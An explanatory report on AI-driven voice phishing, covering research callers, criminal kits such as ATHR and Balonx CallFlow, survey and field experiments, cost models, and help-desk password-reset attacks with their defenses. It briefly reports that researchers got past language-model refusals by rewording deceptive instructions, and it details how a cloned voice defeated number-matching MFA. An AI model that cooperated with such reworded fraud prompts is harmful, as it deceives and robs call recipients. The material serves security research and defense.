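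Unlike ViKing's participants, the people who answered were not playing a role, so this test was more realistic in one respect. But it was a single event, and a slightly different scoring system would have changed the winner. Carpenter also claims that none of the people called suspected they were speaking to a machine. He bases this on how they behaved during the calls and doesn't report that anyone asked them afterwards. He published the account on the blog of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, and used it to promote his book on deepfakes.

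It does show that one AI caller could keep real conversations going well enough to come close to an experienced team. The caller used commercial services that cost no more than $20 a month each. DEF CON has also held a contest in which every competitor was an AI caller, according to DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, an account by the winning team.

### Kits on sale to criminals

A researcher can show that an attack is possible without showing that criminals use it. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes the first of two examples that come closer to showing criminal use. In April 2026, the company, which sells email security, found a platform called ATHR for sale on criminal networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits.

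ATHR is designed to get the victim to place the call. The victim receives an email with a fake security alert and a phone number to call, and either a human operator or an AI agent answers. The AI agent claims there has been suspicious activity on the victim's account and ends by asking for a six-digit code. Meanwhile, the operator can send the victim to a fake login page for one of eight brands, including Google, Microsoft and several cryptocurrency exchanges, and read whatever the victim types. The kit therefore doesn't need an agent that can use a website, a step where Fang and colleagues' agent often failed.

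Abnormal AI published screenshots of the page for writing the AI agent's script, a list of people on fake login pages and a log of captured passwords. One dashboard showed 243 "interactions" and 12 active sessions. Somebody had certainly built the product, and somebody had apparently used it, unless the sellers filled the log with sample data for a demonstration. The report does not break down the interactions, so it is unclear how many were phone calls or how many of those reached the AI agent. It also has no victim count and no recording of an AI call. Abnormal AI based its claim that a single operator could run campaigns against several brands without trained callers on the product's design, and did not observe anybody doing this.

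Group-IB, another security firm, had better access to a Mexican platform called Balonx Sistema, which it described in August 2026. The platform's developer had left code exposed online, and the firm could examine the control panels and victim records. Balonx rents out fake bank pages covering more than 20 financial institutions, charging 3,000 pesos a week for a solo criminal or 6,000 for a team. While a victim is on one of these pages, the operator enters the stolen password at the real bank and shows the victim a new screen asking for the code the bank has just sent.

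A separate module called CallFlow makes AI phone calls. It uses the same parts as ViKing, with a small OpenAI model to write the replies and a commercial synthetic voice for a bank employee called "Carolina". Group-IB found CallFlow's login page, its code, campaigns aimed at several banks and a database of phone numbers. Group-IB calls it an "active development project", so it is unclear how much of it was running. KnowBe4's summary of these findings, *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026), has a more definite title than the evidence supports.

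Group-IB reports that the Balonx platform as a whole had collected the login or financial details of more than 1,100 people since October 2025. The fake bank pages can do this without AI calls, and Group-IB doesn't say whether any of the victims came through CallFlow. Group-IB also estimates earnings of 1,728,000 pesos (about $99,000), but this seems to be the developer's rental income rather than the amount stolen from victims, because it is exactly what 12 users would pay at the cheaper rate over 48 weeks.

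The report's figures for scale also vary, from the code's default limit of 30 simultaneous calls to the hundreds mentioned in the conclusion. At ViKing's average of 109 seconds per attack, even 30 lines in constant use could hold almost 1,000 conversations an hour, though many people wouldn't answer. Group-IB also states that most victims could not tell the voice from a human's, but it reports no test of this.

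Criminals do use voice-phishing software. Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* describes a control panel that at least one group of intruders uses to organise its calls and fake pages. The evidence that criminals use AI callers is weaker, because neither ATHR nor CallFlow has a confirmed victim of an AI call. The lack of confirmed victims fits Whittaker's report that the leading voice-phishing hackers don't use AI. It would also be expected if AI calls had only recently begun, because victims rarely know whether the caller was an AI and the police may never find out.

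### What email filters and caller ID can check

An ATHR attack starts with an email, so a mail filter is the first defense. Many filters look for links to suspicious sites, harmful attachments and senders with a bad reputation. A message that contains only a phone number has no link or attachment to check. The number may be new, and a fake notice about a locked account looks very much like a real one.

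Mail servers also run SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks, which test whether the domain in the "from" address authorised the message. ATHR can fake that address. A strict DMARC policy should catch the forgery if the receiving server enforces it. Abnormal AI reports that such emails nonetheless often pass, particularly when attackers get a legitimate platform to send a notification for them. In that case the email passes correctly, because the platform did send it, but the phone number in it may still be fraudulent. Abnormal AI gives no figure for how often this happens.

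A filter can still hold messages back when their pattern is suspicious, such as when 40 employees receive account warnings with the same phone number within an hour, or when someone who has never had a Coinbase account gets a Coinbase alert. Abnormal AI, which sells this kind of filtering, recommends the approach. It should work better against large campaigns than against a single careful email to one employee.

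Caller ID has a check of its own in the United States, known as STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call starts adds a digital signature, and the company that delivers the call verifies it. The signature includes one of three grades:

- **A:** the phone company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number shown.
- **B:** it knows the customer but can't confirm the right to that number.
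- **C:** it knows only where the call entered its network.

This makes it harder for a fraudster to display a bank's number on a call from somewhere else. It doesn't identify the person speaking or show whether the voice is synthetic or the story true. ViKing's developers rented ordinary phone numbers from a commercial provider. A criminal who did the same under a false name could receive an A, because he would be entitled to use the number. The signature can also get lost when a call passes through older equipment that doesn't use internet technology.

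Against ATHR, caller ID authentication doesn't help at all. The victim dials the number, so there is no incoming caller ID to verify.

### What AI providers and laws can reach

CallFlow depends on commercial AI services, so their providers have a chance to interfere. They can train models to refuse fraudulent requests, but refusals did not stop any of the research systems. The model behind ViKing refused early instructions that openly asked it to deceive people, then cooperated when the team changed the wording. Fang and colleagues also got around GPT-4o's refusals to handle passwords. Carpenter reports that he did not have to work around any refusals.

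These models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more. But a fraudulent support call resembles an honest one. Both callers are polite, mention a problem with an account and ask the person they called to confirm some details, so a model that refused every such conversation would be useless to a real bank. A provider has more evidence when it looks at all the activity of one of its customers. If that customer's agent claims to be calling from one bank in the morning and another in the afternoon, and asks everybody for a one-time code, the provider can close the customer's account.

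The provider of the language model is best placed to notice this, because it handles both sides of the conversation. The company that supplies the voice receives only the agent's words, and the phone company normally knows only the numbers, times and durations. Carpenter similarly says that each service in his own system was working within its permitted uses, and that none of the providers could see what he had built by combining them. A gang that loses an account can open another, or run openly available models on its own computers, where no AI provider can watch or block it. It still needs a phone line, so phone companies keep some control.

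In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers need prior consent for most AI-voice calls to mobile and home phones. Regulators can fine violators, and the people they call can sue for damages. The ruling doesn't ban AI voices, and the consent rule mostly excludes office landlines, which an accounts clerk might answer. The rule also applies to the person who places the call, so it doesn't fit kits that answer calls from victims.

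The EU's AI Act instead requires companies that provide AI systems, under Article 50 and from August 2026, to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also has a rule on marking synthetic audio so that software can detect it, but on a phone call this helps only if software on the recipient's side checks for the mark.

Criminals who are already committing fraud will not obey a law that requires AI callers to identify themselves. Such laws matter more for legitimate companies, including those whose services criminals rent, because a regulator can inspect and fine a voice-agent company in Paris much more easily than it can find the developer of a kit. Even when a company complies, disclosure may not protect the person called, since many of ViKing's participants apparently suspected an AI and answered its questions anyway.

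Much of the protection therefore still depends on what people do after they pick up the phone. Group-IB advises bank customers to hang up and call the number on the back of their card. This check, known as callback verification, works the same way whether the caller is a person or a machine. Calling the number in an ATHR email does not give the same protection, though it may feel similar, because the attacker supplied that number. Group-IB also recommends hardware keys, but they would not protect a card PIN or stop someone from installing the fake security app that Balonx distributes.

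## How 4,100 adults responded to AI voices, and what the calls cost

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (July 2026), Heiding and colleagues compared AI callers with human ones, which ViKing's main experiment had not done. Their survey experiment included 4,100 people representative of adult internet users in the United States. Some AI voices did about as well as human ones, but the researchers estimated that even the best would earn an attacker only about $3 per hour of calls.

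### What participants heard

The researchers tested six voice systems: Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. They used human callers as a baseline. They randomly assigned each participant to one of 37 conditions, and each participant heard one recording or read one transcript.

There were five scams. Two callers claimed to offer account support, one for MasterCard and one for Gmail, and a third asked for a donation. The other two scams were more personal. One was a story about a grandmother and the police, and the other was a plea from a sister in distress, whose voice was an ElevenLabs clone. Participants rated the caller's sentiment, persuasiveness, trustworthiness and human-likeness on five-point scales, and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

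The team also tested neutral conversations with no scam, in which Sesame and an ElevenLabs clone sounded about as human as a real person. The AI callers scored lower on all four scales when they were running a scam, and the transcripts showed the same drop. Since transcripts have no voice, the story itself must have made people wary. The voice may have added to this. Several of the 12 people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said the way AI callers spoke made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing.

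Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) points out that participants judged recordings of somebody else's call, without the pressure of having to answer one themselves. The researchers had also cut the AI systems' refusals, their disclaimers and the beeps between turns from the recordings. An attacker who runs an open model may not face these obstacles, but one who rents a commercial service probably would. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, which makes one of the systems tested, although that system did not do especially well.

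### How many people said yes

The compliance rate in this study is the share of people who said they would comply or were unsure. Across the five scams, it was 16.5%. The cloned sister scenario had the highest rate, 36.1%, but Help Net Security reports that only 6.5% of the people in that scenario said yes. The other 29.6% were unsure. If yes answers made up the same proportion of the compliance rate in the other scams, about 3% of all participants would have said yes.

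Someone who gives an unsure answer may still help an attacker by staying on the line long enough for a second attempt, or she may hang up and phone her real sister. A recording can't show which she would do.

The paper compares the scams by their odds ratios. The odds of complying are the share of people who comply divided by the share who don't, so the sister scam's 36.1% rate means odds of 0.361/0.639, or about 0.57. Those odds were 5.33 times the MasterCard scam's, which implies that the MasterCard scam had odds of about 0.11 and a rate of about 10%. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other scams. Its figures are approximate because the published ratios may adjust for other differences between the groups.

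| Scam | Odds of complying, compared with MasterCard | Implied rate (yes or unsure) |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard support | 1 | about 10% |
| Gmail support | no significant difference | – |
| Donation | about 3 | about 24% |
| Grandmother and police | 3.1 | about 25% |
| Cloned sister in distress | 5.33 | 36.1% (reported) |

People were nearly four times as likely to go along with the sister's cloned voice as with the MasterCard caller. The odds ratio is higher, at more than five, because it compares odds rather than probabilities.

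These rates are also imprecise. If the 37 conditions were equal in size, each had about 111 people. A rate of 36.1% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 45%, and the 6.5% who said yes would be about seven people.

The cloned voice may not explain the high rate. Human callers got 32.6% in the donation scam, and a gap of 3.5 points between groups of this size could easily be chance. The cloned voice and the sister's plea were also tested together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. The clone imitated a researcher whom none of the participants knew, so they had to imagine that she was their sister. People might be far more likely to be fooled by a clone of their own sister because they would recognise her voice, but they might also notice mistakes that a stranger would miss.

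### Persuasiveness and a human-sounding voice

Persuasiveness was the rating that best predicted compliance. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of complying by 2.58. For a listener with a 10% chance of complying, one more point would raise the chance to about 22%, and two more points to about 43%. Human-likeness did not predict compliance once the analysis took the other ratings into account.

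The script probably matters most, as Help Net Security concludes, because the rates varied so much between stories. The ratings are weak evidence for this. Participants rated the caller and gave their answer after hearing the same recording, so someone already inclined to comply may have rated the caller as persuasive for that reason.

The four ratings were also correlated. If a natural voice led people to comply by making the caller more persuasive, an analysis that compared only equally persuasive callers would find no effect of voice, even though the voice had mattered. "Persuasiveness" also covers delivery, which depends on the voice system as well as the script.

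A cleaner test would use the same script with different voices and count how many people comply. *Can You Tell It's AI?* comes close to this. Human and AI speakers delivered identical scam scripts, and the researchers varied features such as urgency and pauses. But participants only said whether they thought each voice was human and how sure they were, not whether they would have complied.

The interviews suggest, as ViKing's calls did, that recognising an AI doesn't always end the conversation. One person compared a caller to software repeating what its programmer had given it, but kept engaging with it. Others heard fast, uneven speech and took the caller for a nervous call-centre worker. An employee who has learned to listen for odd speech could therefore notice it and still attribute it to a nervous human caller.

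### What "this sounds like AI" tells a listener

Heiding and colleagues report that participants in the voice conditions correctly identified AI callers 70.3% of the time, but human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. Because they mistook more than half of the human callers for AI, the 70.3% figure alone does not show that they could tell the two apart.

Suppose someone listens to 200 calls, half from AI systems and half from people. At these rates, she will say "AI" for about 70 of the AI calls and between 54 and 76 of the human calls. When she says "AI", she will be right between 48% and 56% of the time. Any given caller already had a 50% chance of being an AI, so her judgement adds almost no information.

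Her judgement that a caller is human isn't much better, and will be right between 45% and 61% of the time.

The result is similar if AI calls are rarer, say one in ten. When a listener says "AI", the chance that the caller is one moves from 10% to between 9% and 13%. A listener who ignored the voices and said "AI" at random to seven callers in ten would correctly identify 70% of the AI callers and 30% of the human ones. These rates are within the range the participants achieved, so the 70.3% could come entirely from a general suspicion of callers.

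Experience with AI didn't seem to help. People who never used AI detected it 54.4% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those who used it often or very often, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are well below 70.3%, so they probably include the transcripts, where accuracy was 53.0%. Sesame was the hardest system to recognise, but participants still called it an AI 66.3% of the time.

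Researchers at Abertay University tested warnings about AI voices in two experiments with 300 Scottish participants, according to LBC's *Educating people about life-like AI can help prevent ‘devastating’ scams*. Short messages explaining that AI can imitate regional accents made people less likely to assume that a voice was human, but did not improve their ability to tell AI voices from human ones. Messages that mentioned only the danger of scams had little effect.

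Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* nevertheless suggests that banks and phone companies include such messages in their security prompts. More suspicion may well prevent some fraud, since a wrong guess does little harm if the person then calls back on a known number. But honest callers, such as a fraud team phoning a customer about a stolen card, now have to persuade people who may well mistake them for machines.

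In a June 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults for the card issuer Credit One Bank, over half said they had stopped answering calls from numbers they didn't recognise, according to Boston 25 News' *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers*. Nearly half said they wouldn't trust any message from a bank until they had called the bank back on a known number. These answers are also self-reported, and people may be less careful than they say.

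### What people did when the phone rang

An older experiment recorded what employees did during a scam call at work. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues called the work phones of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University in March 2017. They did not tell the employees about the study beforehand, which the university's ethics board had approved.

An automatic dialler played employees a recorded message that asked them to press 1. A second message asked for the last four digits of their social security number. To protect the employees, the system recorded only that they had pressed a key, not which one. It then explained the experiment and asked whether they had believed the call.

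Of the 3,000 people, 256 pressed 1 and 148 (4.9%) entered at least one digit. Some of those 148 had recognized the scam and said afterwards that they had typed a false number. Tu and colleagues therefore subtracted the 37 people who said they had not been convinced, leaving 111 (3.7%). A few of the others may also have typed false numbers without saying so.

This rate is much lower than the 16.5% in the 2026 survey, but the two rates are shares of different groups. Everyone in the survey heard or read the scam, while the vast majority of the 2017 calls reached voicemail. If one employee in five listened to the message, for example, 3.7% of everyone called would be about 18% of those who heard it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people exaggerate their willingness to comply, but an attacker who pays for every call still can't use the survey's rate as the success rate of a call.

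The field study also used only a fixed recording. An AI caller, which can answer questions and respond to doubts, might have tricked more people.

The story made a large difference here too. The researchers tested ten versions of the call, each on 300 people. Only one person fell for a message supposedly from the tax authority about an unclaimed tax return, while 31 fell for a message about withheld pay, supposedly from an internal department called "W-2 Administration". The researchers had invented the department and added its name to the university's phone directory so that it appeared on the screen when the phone rang.

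Without the name on the screen, the same message about pay still tricked 21 people. A message about a tax lawsuit tricked only six, even though it used the same local area code and the same kind of synthetic voice. Pretending to be a colleague therefore seems to have helped a lot, as it did at Odido. The abstract credits fake caller ID instead, but the difference between 31 and 21 was not statistically significant. The area code did make a significant difference, since the tax lawsuit message tricked 12 people when it came from a toll-free number and only two when it came from a Washington number.

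Tu and colleagues also compared a human voice with a synthetic one reading the same announcement. Six people fell for the human voice and two for the synthetic one. With numbers this small, the result is consistent both with the voice making little difference and with a human voice being three times as effective.

The large number of calls soon attracted attention. The university's journalism school identified the scam less than three hours after the first call and later emailed its staff a warning. The telephone office started blocking the calls after about four and a half hours because they were overloading its lines. An attacker who calls everyone at one organisation gives it a similar chance to react, but spreading the same calls across hundreds of organisations would make them harder to notice.

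### What an hour of calls earns

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a developer would need 260 hours to build an AI calling system, which would cost $16,120 at $62 an hour. They also give the number of days of nonstop calling needed to recover this cost. Dividing $16,120 by the hours in those days gives the hourly profit.

| Voice system | Days to recover the cost | Implied hourly profit |
|---|---|---|
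| ElevenLabs | 226 | $2.97 |
| Gemini | 282 | $2.38 |
| Sesame | 655 | $1.03 |

The results match the range of $1 to $3 in the team's summary. The other three systems lost money. Sesame earned the least of the profitable three, even though it was the hardest to recognise as an AI. ElevenLabs supplied the cloned voice in the most effective scam, so its higher profit may be partly due to the sister's story.

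These recovery times are for one phone line. The attacker pays for development only once, so with 100 lines and the same profit on each, they would recover the cost in a little over two days using ElevenLabs and in under seven using Sesame. Running that many lines would require many more phone numbers, accounts that the AI providers haven't closed and ways of collecting the stolen money. Buying a ready-made kit such as ATHR could avoid most of the development work.

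A human caller in the United States would lose $27 an hour. According to Help Net Security, the paper uses an hourly wage of $34.55, so the caller would bring in about $7.55 an hour after any other costs. The calls would lose money at any wage above that amount.

The profit from an hour of calls is *nqv* − *c*, where *n* is the number of calls, *q* the chance that a call succeeds, *v* the money from a success and *c* the cost of the hour. Attackers don't have to pay American wages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), by the same research group, also used the average Russian wage of $5.47 in its cost model for email. Its lead author, Heiding, has given $2 as an example of what a worker in the Philippines might earn.

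The next table shows how hourly profit changes with the wage and the success rate. It assumes that all callers bring in the same $7.55 at the original success rate, which would put running costs at about $4.58 an hour for ElevenLabs and $6.52 for Sesame. The real figures surely differ somewhat, since the systems weren't equally persuasive.

| Caller | Half the success rate | Original rate | Double the rate |
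|---|---|---|---|
| Person at $34.55 an hour | −$31 | −$27 | −$19 |
| Person at $5.47 an hour | −$2 | $2 | $10 |
| Person at $2 an hour | $2 | $6 | $13 |
| ElevenLabs | −$1 | $3 | $11 |
| Sesame | −$3 | $1 | $9 |

Under these assumptions, Sesame's profit disappears if the success rate falls by 14%, and ElevenLabs' if it falls by 39%. The estimated success rate could be off by much more than that. In the sister scenario, for instance, counting only the people who said yes would lower the compliance rate by 82%.

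The person who earns $2 an hour does better than either AI system in every column. Heiding also writes in an online comment that such a worker would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects this to change in the coming years. If an AI and a person are equally persuasive and make the same number of calls, the AI is more profitable only if an hour of it costs less than an hour of wages, regardless of the success rate.

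Older evidence on running costs is less favourable to the attacker. In 2024, running ViKing cost Figueiredo and colleagues about 39 cents per attack, or about $13 for an hour of continuous conversation. That is more than the $7.55 the attacker would earn in that time. Prices have probably fallen since then, but an AI caller would have to cost less than $2 an hour to undercut the cheapest workers in the table.

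In the group's email model, using AI was already more profitable than working without it in every case, even at the Russian wage. An email costs a few cents and the recipient can read it at any time, while a voice agent needs computing power for the whole conversation.

Help Net Security also notes that scam operations in Southeast Asia have made money from phone fraud for years. It argues that AI reduces the need for office space and for staff who speak the right language. This seems more convincing than the claim that AI makes such calls profitable for the first time. A gang that can't find Danish speakers for $2 an hour might well pay $5 for software that speaks Danish.

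The margins are so thin that both AI systems in the table would lose money if callback verification or a hardware key stopped half of the successful calls. The $2 caller would still make a profit, so the same measures might not drive a call centre out of business.

### Cheap automation or superhuman persuasion

Heiding and colleagues conclude that today's AI callers are dangerous mainly because they automate calls cheaply, not because they persuade people better than any human could. They don't rule out that future systems could do so. Their results partly support this conclusion, since the best AI voices were usually about as effective as the human ones. But the study used recordings, which can't adapt when a listener sounds doubtful, so it couldn't have detected an AI that was unusually good at adapting.

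Evidence from text scams, by contrast, already suggests that AI can be more persuasive than people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2026 study of romance scams, compared an AI agent with human operators over a week of conversation. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators. In a separate test, popular safety filters detected none of the romance-scam conversations.

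This advantage may not carry over to a short phone call, and the AI's lead in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues probably wouldn't either. But a romance scammer has days to build trust and can benefit from an AI system that never gets tired or forgets to reply. Superhuman persuasion might therefore become a risk first in scams that take weeks.

The claim about cheap automation could also be wrong, at least for gangs with access to cheap labour. They would have little reason to switch if AI callers continue to cost more per hour than these workers and persuade no more people. Automation seems to be further along in text scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* finds that scam organisations already use language models widely and that 87% of their labour is routine conversation that software could take over.

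A field trial like the one in Arizona could test both claims. Researchers would have AI systems and experienced human callers phone employees at random with the same request, and would record the cost of each call. If the AI persuaded clearly more of the people who answered, its persuasiveness would be a danger in its own right. If it persuaded about as many for less money, that would support Heiding and colleagues' claim.

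## Phone calls to the help desk for a password reset

Help-desk staff can reset passwords and register new phones for people who are locked out, so an attacker who persuades one may not need to deceive anyone else. Criminals were making such calls before good voice clones were easy to get. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes a criminal group, active since at least early 2022, that posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change multi-factor authentication settings.

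### Two costly attacks with no sign of AI

In September 2023, attackers disrupted slot machines, room keys and booking systems at MGM Resorts, a casino and hotel company. MGM told investors the next month that the attack would cost it about $100 million in earnings, plus less than $10 million in one-off expenses. It also said the attackers had taken customers' personal data. TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack* lists MGM among the targets of Scattered Spider, a hacking group that phones help desks, poses as an employee and asks for a password reset.

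The cost figures are fairly reliable because regulators can punish a listed company for misleading its investors. The details of the call are less certain. The popular claim that it took only ten minutes comes from the attackers' side and became public through a social media post by vx-underground, a group that archives malware.

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), told MPs in July 2025 that attackers had got in on 17 April through a "sophisticated impersonation" of one of its third-party users, according to the Irish Examiner's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party*. The company noticed them two days later. Specops, a company that sells identity checks for help desks, says in an Infosecurity Magazine article that the M&S and MGM attacks both started with a phone call to the service desk. That is plausible, but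 Norman's phrase would also fit an impersonation by email or chat.

Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S Chair Details Ransomware Attack, Declines to Confirm if Payment Was Made* reports that Norman confirmed the attack involved ransomware but would not say whether M&S had paid. He put the loss at roughly £10 million in profit for each week without online sales and about £300 million altogether, of which M&S expected to recover more than a third from insurance, according to DIGIT. At that weekly rate, the loss would take 30 weeks to reach £300 million, but less than 12 weeks had passed since the break-in, so the estimate must include other losses or ones still to come.

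The Grocer quotes Norman as saying that an attacker "only has to be lucky once" among 50,000 people. Someone who calls the help desk can pose as any of the 50,000 but has to fool one of the much smaller group who answer the phone. A company can change how a few dozen agents handle resets far more easily than it can make 50,000 people suspicious.

No evidence has emerged that either attack used AI. Specops has a commercial reason to connect them with AI, since its article is about AI impersonation at the service desk. But it describes synthetic voices as an addition to the group's methods and doesn't claim that the callers used them. Both cases, like Odido, are therefore examples of what people can do without AI.

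### An authorised test with a cloned voice

In TechTarget, the ethical hacker Rob Shapland describes a call that did use AI. He posed as IT and phoned an employee, the reverse of Scattered Spider's approach. A large business had asked him to try to get into a senior leader's email account. He already had a working password, because the man had also used it on other services that were later breached. The account also required confirmation in Microsoft Authenticator, an app on the man's phone.

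Shapland called using a clone of a senior IT manager's voice. He said maintenance had triggered the login request and asked the man to type a two-digit number into the app. The man, who had worked there for 15 years, entered it, and Shapland could then open the man's email and shared files.

Number matching was the control that failed. Older apps only asked the user to tap "approve", and attackers would send repeated requests until a user tapped it to stop them coming. With number matching, the login page displays a number that the user has to type into the app. Someone who isn't trying to log in doesn't have the number, so they can't approve the request by accident. But this works only if the person looking at the login page is also the person holding the phone. Shapland had the login page and his target had the phone, so he gave the target the number during the call.

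As in the accounts clerk's case, both proofs were valid and the server had no information about the call, so it recorded a normal login.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to US federal agencies and are voluntary for companies, no longer accept plain approval requests like the one the accounts clerk received. They accept methods in which the user copies a number from the login page to the phone, but don't class them as phishing-resistant. The guidelines also call for at least six digits, which makes the number harder to guess, but Shapland could have read out six digits as easily as two.

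A better password check might have stopped the caller before he phoned the help desk. NIST requires organisations to compare each new password with a list that includes passwords from earlier breaches, and to force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. The comparison happens when the user chooses the password, so the organisation will miss a later leak unless it keeps checking.

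The test shows that a cloned voice can go undetected in a live conversation with an experienced employee, but not that the clone was necessary. Shapland had used phone calls in his tests for years before voice cloning improved, and this was one call to one person, with no comparison call in an ordinary voice. TechTarget also doesn't report whether the target knew the IT manager's voice. If he didn't, any confident caller might have done as well.

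A hardware key would have stopped this attack because it has to be connected to the computer that is logging in, and that computer was Shapland's. Hardware keys also defeat copied login pages by checking the site's address, but that check wouldn't have helped here because Shapland was on the real page. A phone can also hold such a key and use it to log in on a nearby computer. NIST then requires a wireless link with a range of at most 240 metres, the longest it expects from Bluetooth, so a caller in another town still couldn't use it.

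### Why account recovery can undo a strong login

When people lose the security keys or phones they use to log in, a company needs a way to let them back in. NIST calls this process "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms". There are often few ways left to check who the person is, and call centres are expensive to run, so organisations tend to choose cheap checks. NIST adds that an attacker can also use social engineering when a person handles the request.

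Suppose an attacker calls the help desk and poses as an employee who has lost her phone. The agent believes him, removes her phone from the account and registers his. The login system then accepts his phone as it would have accepted hers, however strong the cryptography is.

Suppose an attacker has a chance *a* of getting in through the login and a chance *r* of getting in through account recovery. If the two are independent and he tries both, his overall chance is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). With invented values of 10% for each, that is 19%. Phishing-resistant keys might reduce *a* to almost zero, but his overall chance would still be about 10%. It could rise if attackers shifted their effort from logins to recovery.

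Intruders can also move too quickly for anyone to reverse a bad reset in time. In one case that CrowdStrike (2026) describes, a group it calls Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. SecurityBrief US reports that such intruders quickly register their own MFA devices. The company then has to find and remove those devices as well as change the password.

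NIST treats a forgotten password differently from true account recovery. An employee who has forgotten her password but still has her other login methods can use those to prove who she is and set a new password. She doesn't need to convince an agent, so a company can take many ordinary password resets away from the help desk. NIST also says that nobody should be able to use one kind of factor to obtain a different kind, so a caller who knows only the password should not be able to get a new MFA device.

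For an account that needs two factors, NIST accepts three routes to recovery:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as one that the user printed out earlier and one sent by text message
- one recovery code plus a login method that the user still has
- a repeat of the identity check from when the account was set up, if there was one.

The guidelines allow an organisation to add its own reset method, including a conversation with a help-desk agent, if it analyses the risk and documents the decision. They do not specify how the agent should handle the reset.

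NIST's recovery rules also leave a gap at its highest grade of login, which requires a phishing-resistant method with a secret that nobody can copy off the device. Unless the user originally passed the strictest identity check, which takes place in person, the recovery rules are the same as for the grade below. Someone with a hardware key could therefore recover her account with a printed code and a texted one, and a caller could persuade her to read him both. A company that buys hardware keys to protect itself from such calls needs stricter recovery rules than NIST's minimum.

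### What each safeguard leaves open

The table compares six safeguards. Either the employee or the help-desk agent may be the person deceived.

| Safeguard | What a deceived person can still give away | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The answers, or a reset for anyone who has them | Little time, though people forget their answers |
| Callback verification | A false confirmation from the real employee | A few minutes, but no use if the phone is lost |
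| Manager approval | Approval for a caller whose identity nobody has checked | The manager's time, and delays at night or on holidays |
| Identity documents | A copy of the document, or a reset for someone with a good fake | Less privacy, and travel if the check is in person |
| Waiting period | The chance to cancel, if the employee ignores the warning | Hours or days without access |
| Phishing-resistant authentication | No login code, but possibly an open session or approval of the attacker's own key | Buying, carrying and replacing keys |

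**Knowledge questions** are the weakest of these because the answers, such as a date of birth or a manager's name, are not secret. Dickinson Wright points out that company websites, LinkedIn and data from earlier breaches supply much of what an impostor needs. An employee also can't change her date of birth after a breach. NIST forbids organisations from asking people to set up security questions when they choose a password.

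**Callback verification** is much better, because the attacker must also control the employee's phone or deceive the employee. It fails if the help desk lets a caller change the number on file and then calls that number. NIST therefore requires users to log in before changing the number used for login codes, as they must before registering any new login method. An attacker may also persuade the mobile operator to redirect the employee's number to him. Many of the people who most need recovery can't receive a callback, because they have lost their phone.

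Requiring a manager's approval means the attacker has to fool a second person, but it helps only if the manager contacts the employee separately. A manager who gets a message asking whether an employee needs a new phone may say yes because the employee does need one, without knowing who is calling the help desk.

NIST allows a similar method called a recovery contact, a trusted person who receives a code and passes it to the user. Voice clones may be a bigger threat here than at the help desk. An agent at a large company has probably never heard Anna speak, but her manager has, so the manager could trust a good copy of her voice. Checking with a manager is also harder for contractors, because their manager may work for another company and the help desk may not know who that is. This may matter in cases like M&S.

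Identity documents are most reliable when someone compares them with the person face to face. A remote check is more convenient, but the agent may be looking at a forged passport or a synthetic face, and the company may have to store copies that thieves could steal. NIST warns that faces and fingerprints are not secrets, and it requires facial recognition systems to include a check for fakes. It bans voice comparison, so a help desk can't meet the guidelines by identifying callers by their voices.

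**Waiting periods** give the real employee time to object. NIST says recovery may involve long waits, and it requires notifying the user every time. The user should have at least two addresses on file, so that an attacker who controls one can't hide the warning. But if the theft takes five minutes, a notice without a delay would often come too late. The employee also has to take the notice seriously. Shapland's target accepted "maintenance" as the explanation for an unexpected login request, and someone else might accept it for a recovery notice.

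If 5% of the people in a 5,000-person company lost their only key each year, the company would lose 250 working days a year to a one-day delay. It could instead restore email at once and delay only the more dangerous actions, such as large downloads or changes to other accounts. The consultancy Gartner recommends linking suspicious messages with recovery attempts and newly added devices, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*. This could help a company decide which resets to hold for longer.

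Phishing-resistant authentication protects the login without, in NIST's words, "relying on the vigilance" of the user, but attackers can still target the steps before and after it. NIST warns that an attacker may trick someone into using or handing over the code that links a new key to an account. A caller can also ask an employee to open a remote session after she has logged in, as in the Quick Assist case that Talos described.

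Keys do make strict recovery easier if each employee has two. NIST recommends at least two separate login methods for this reason. If the chance of losing each key is 5% a year and the losses are independent, only 0.25% of employees lose both. In the company of 5,000, that is about 13 people a year instead of 250, few enough that the company could reasonably ask them to come to an office with a passport. The losses won't be independent if people carry both keys in the same bag, so one should stay at home or in a locked drawer.

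Even a good identity check doesn't help if the agent skips it. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that in many of the tests run by Keepnet, a training company, help desk agents sensed that something was wrong but the caller rushed them so much that they never started verification. Training had little effect on clicks on phishing emails in the UC San Diego trial, and Keepnet itself argues that email training doesn't teach an agent to refuse a caller who claims to be a stranded executive.

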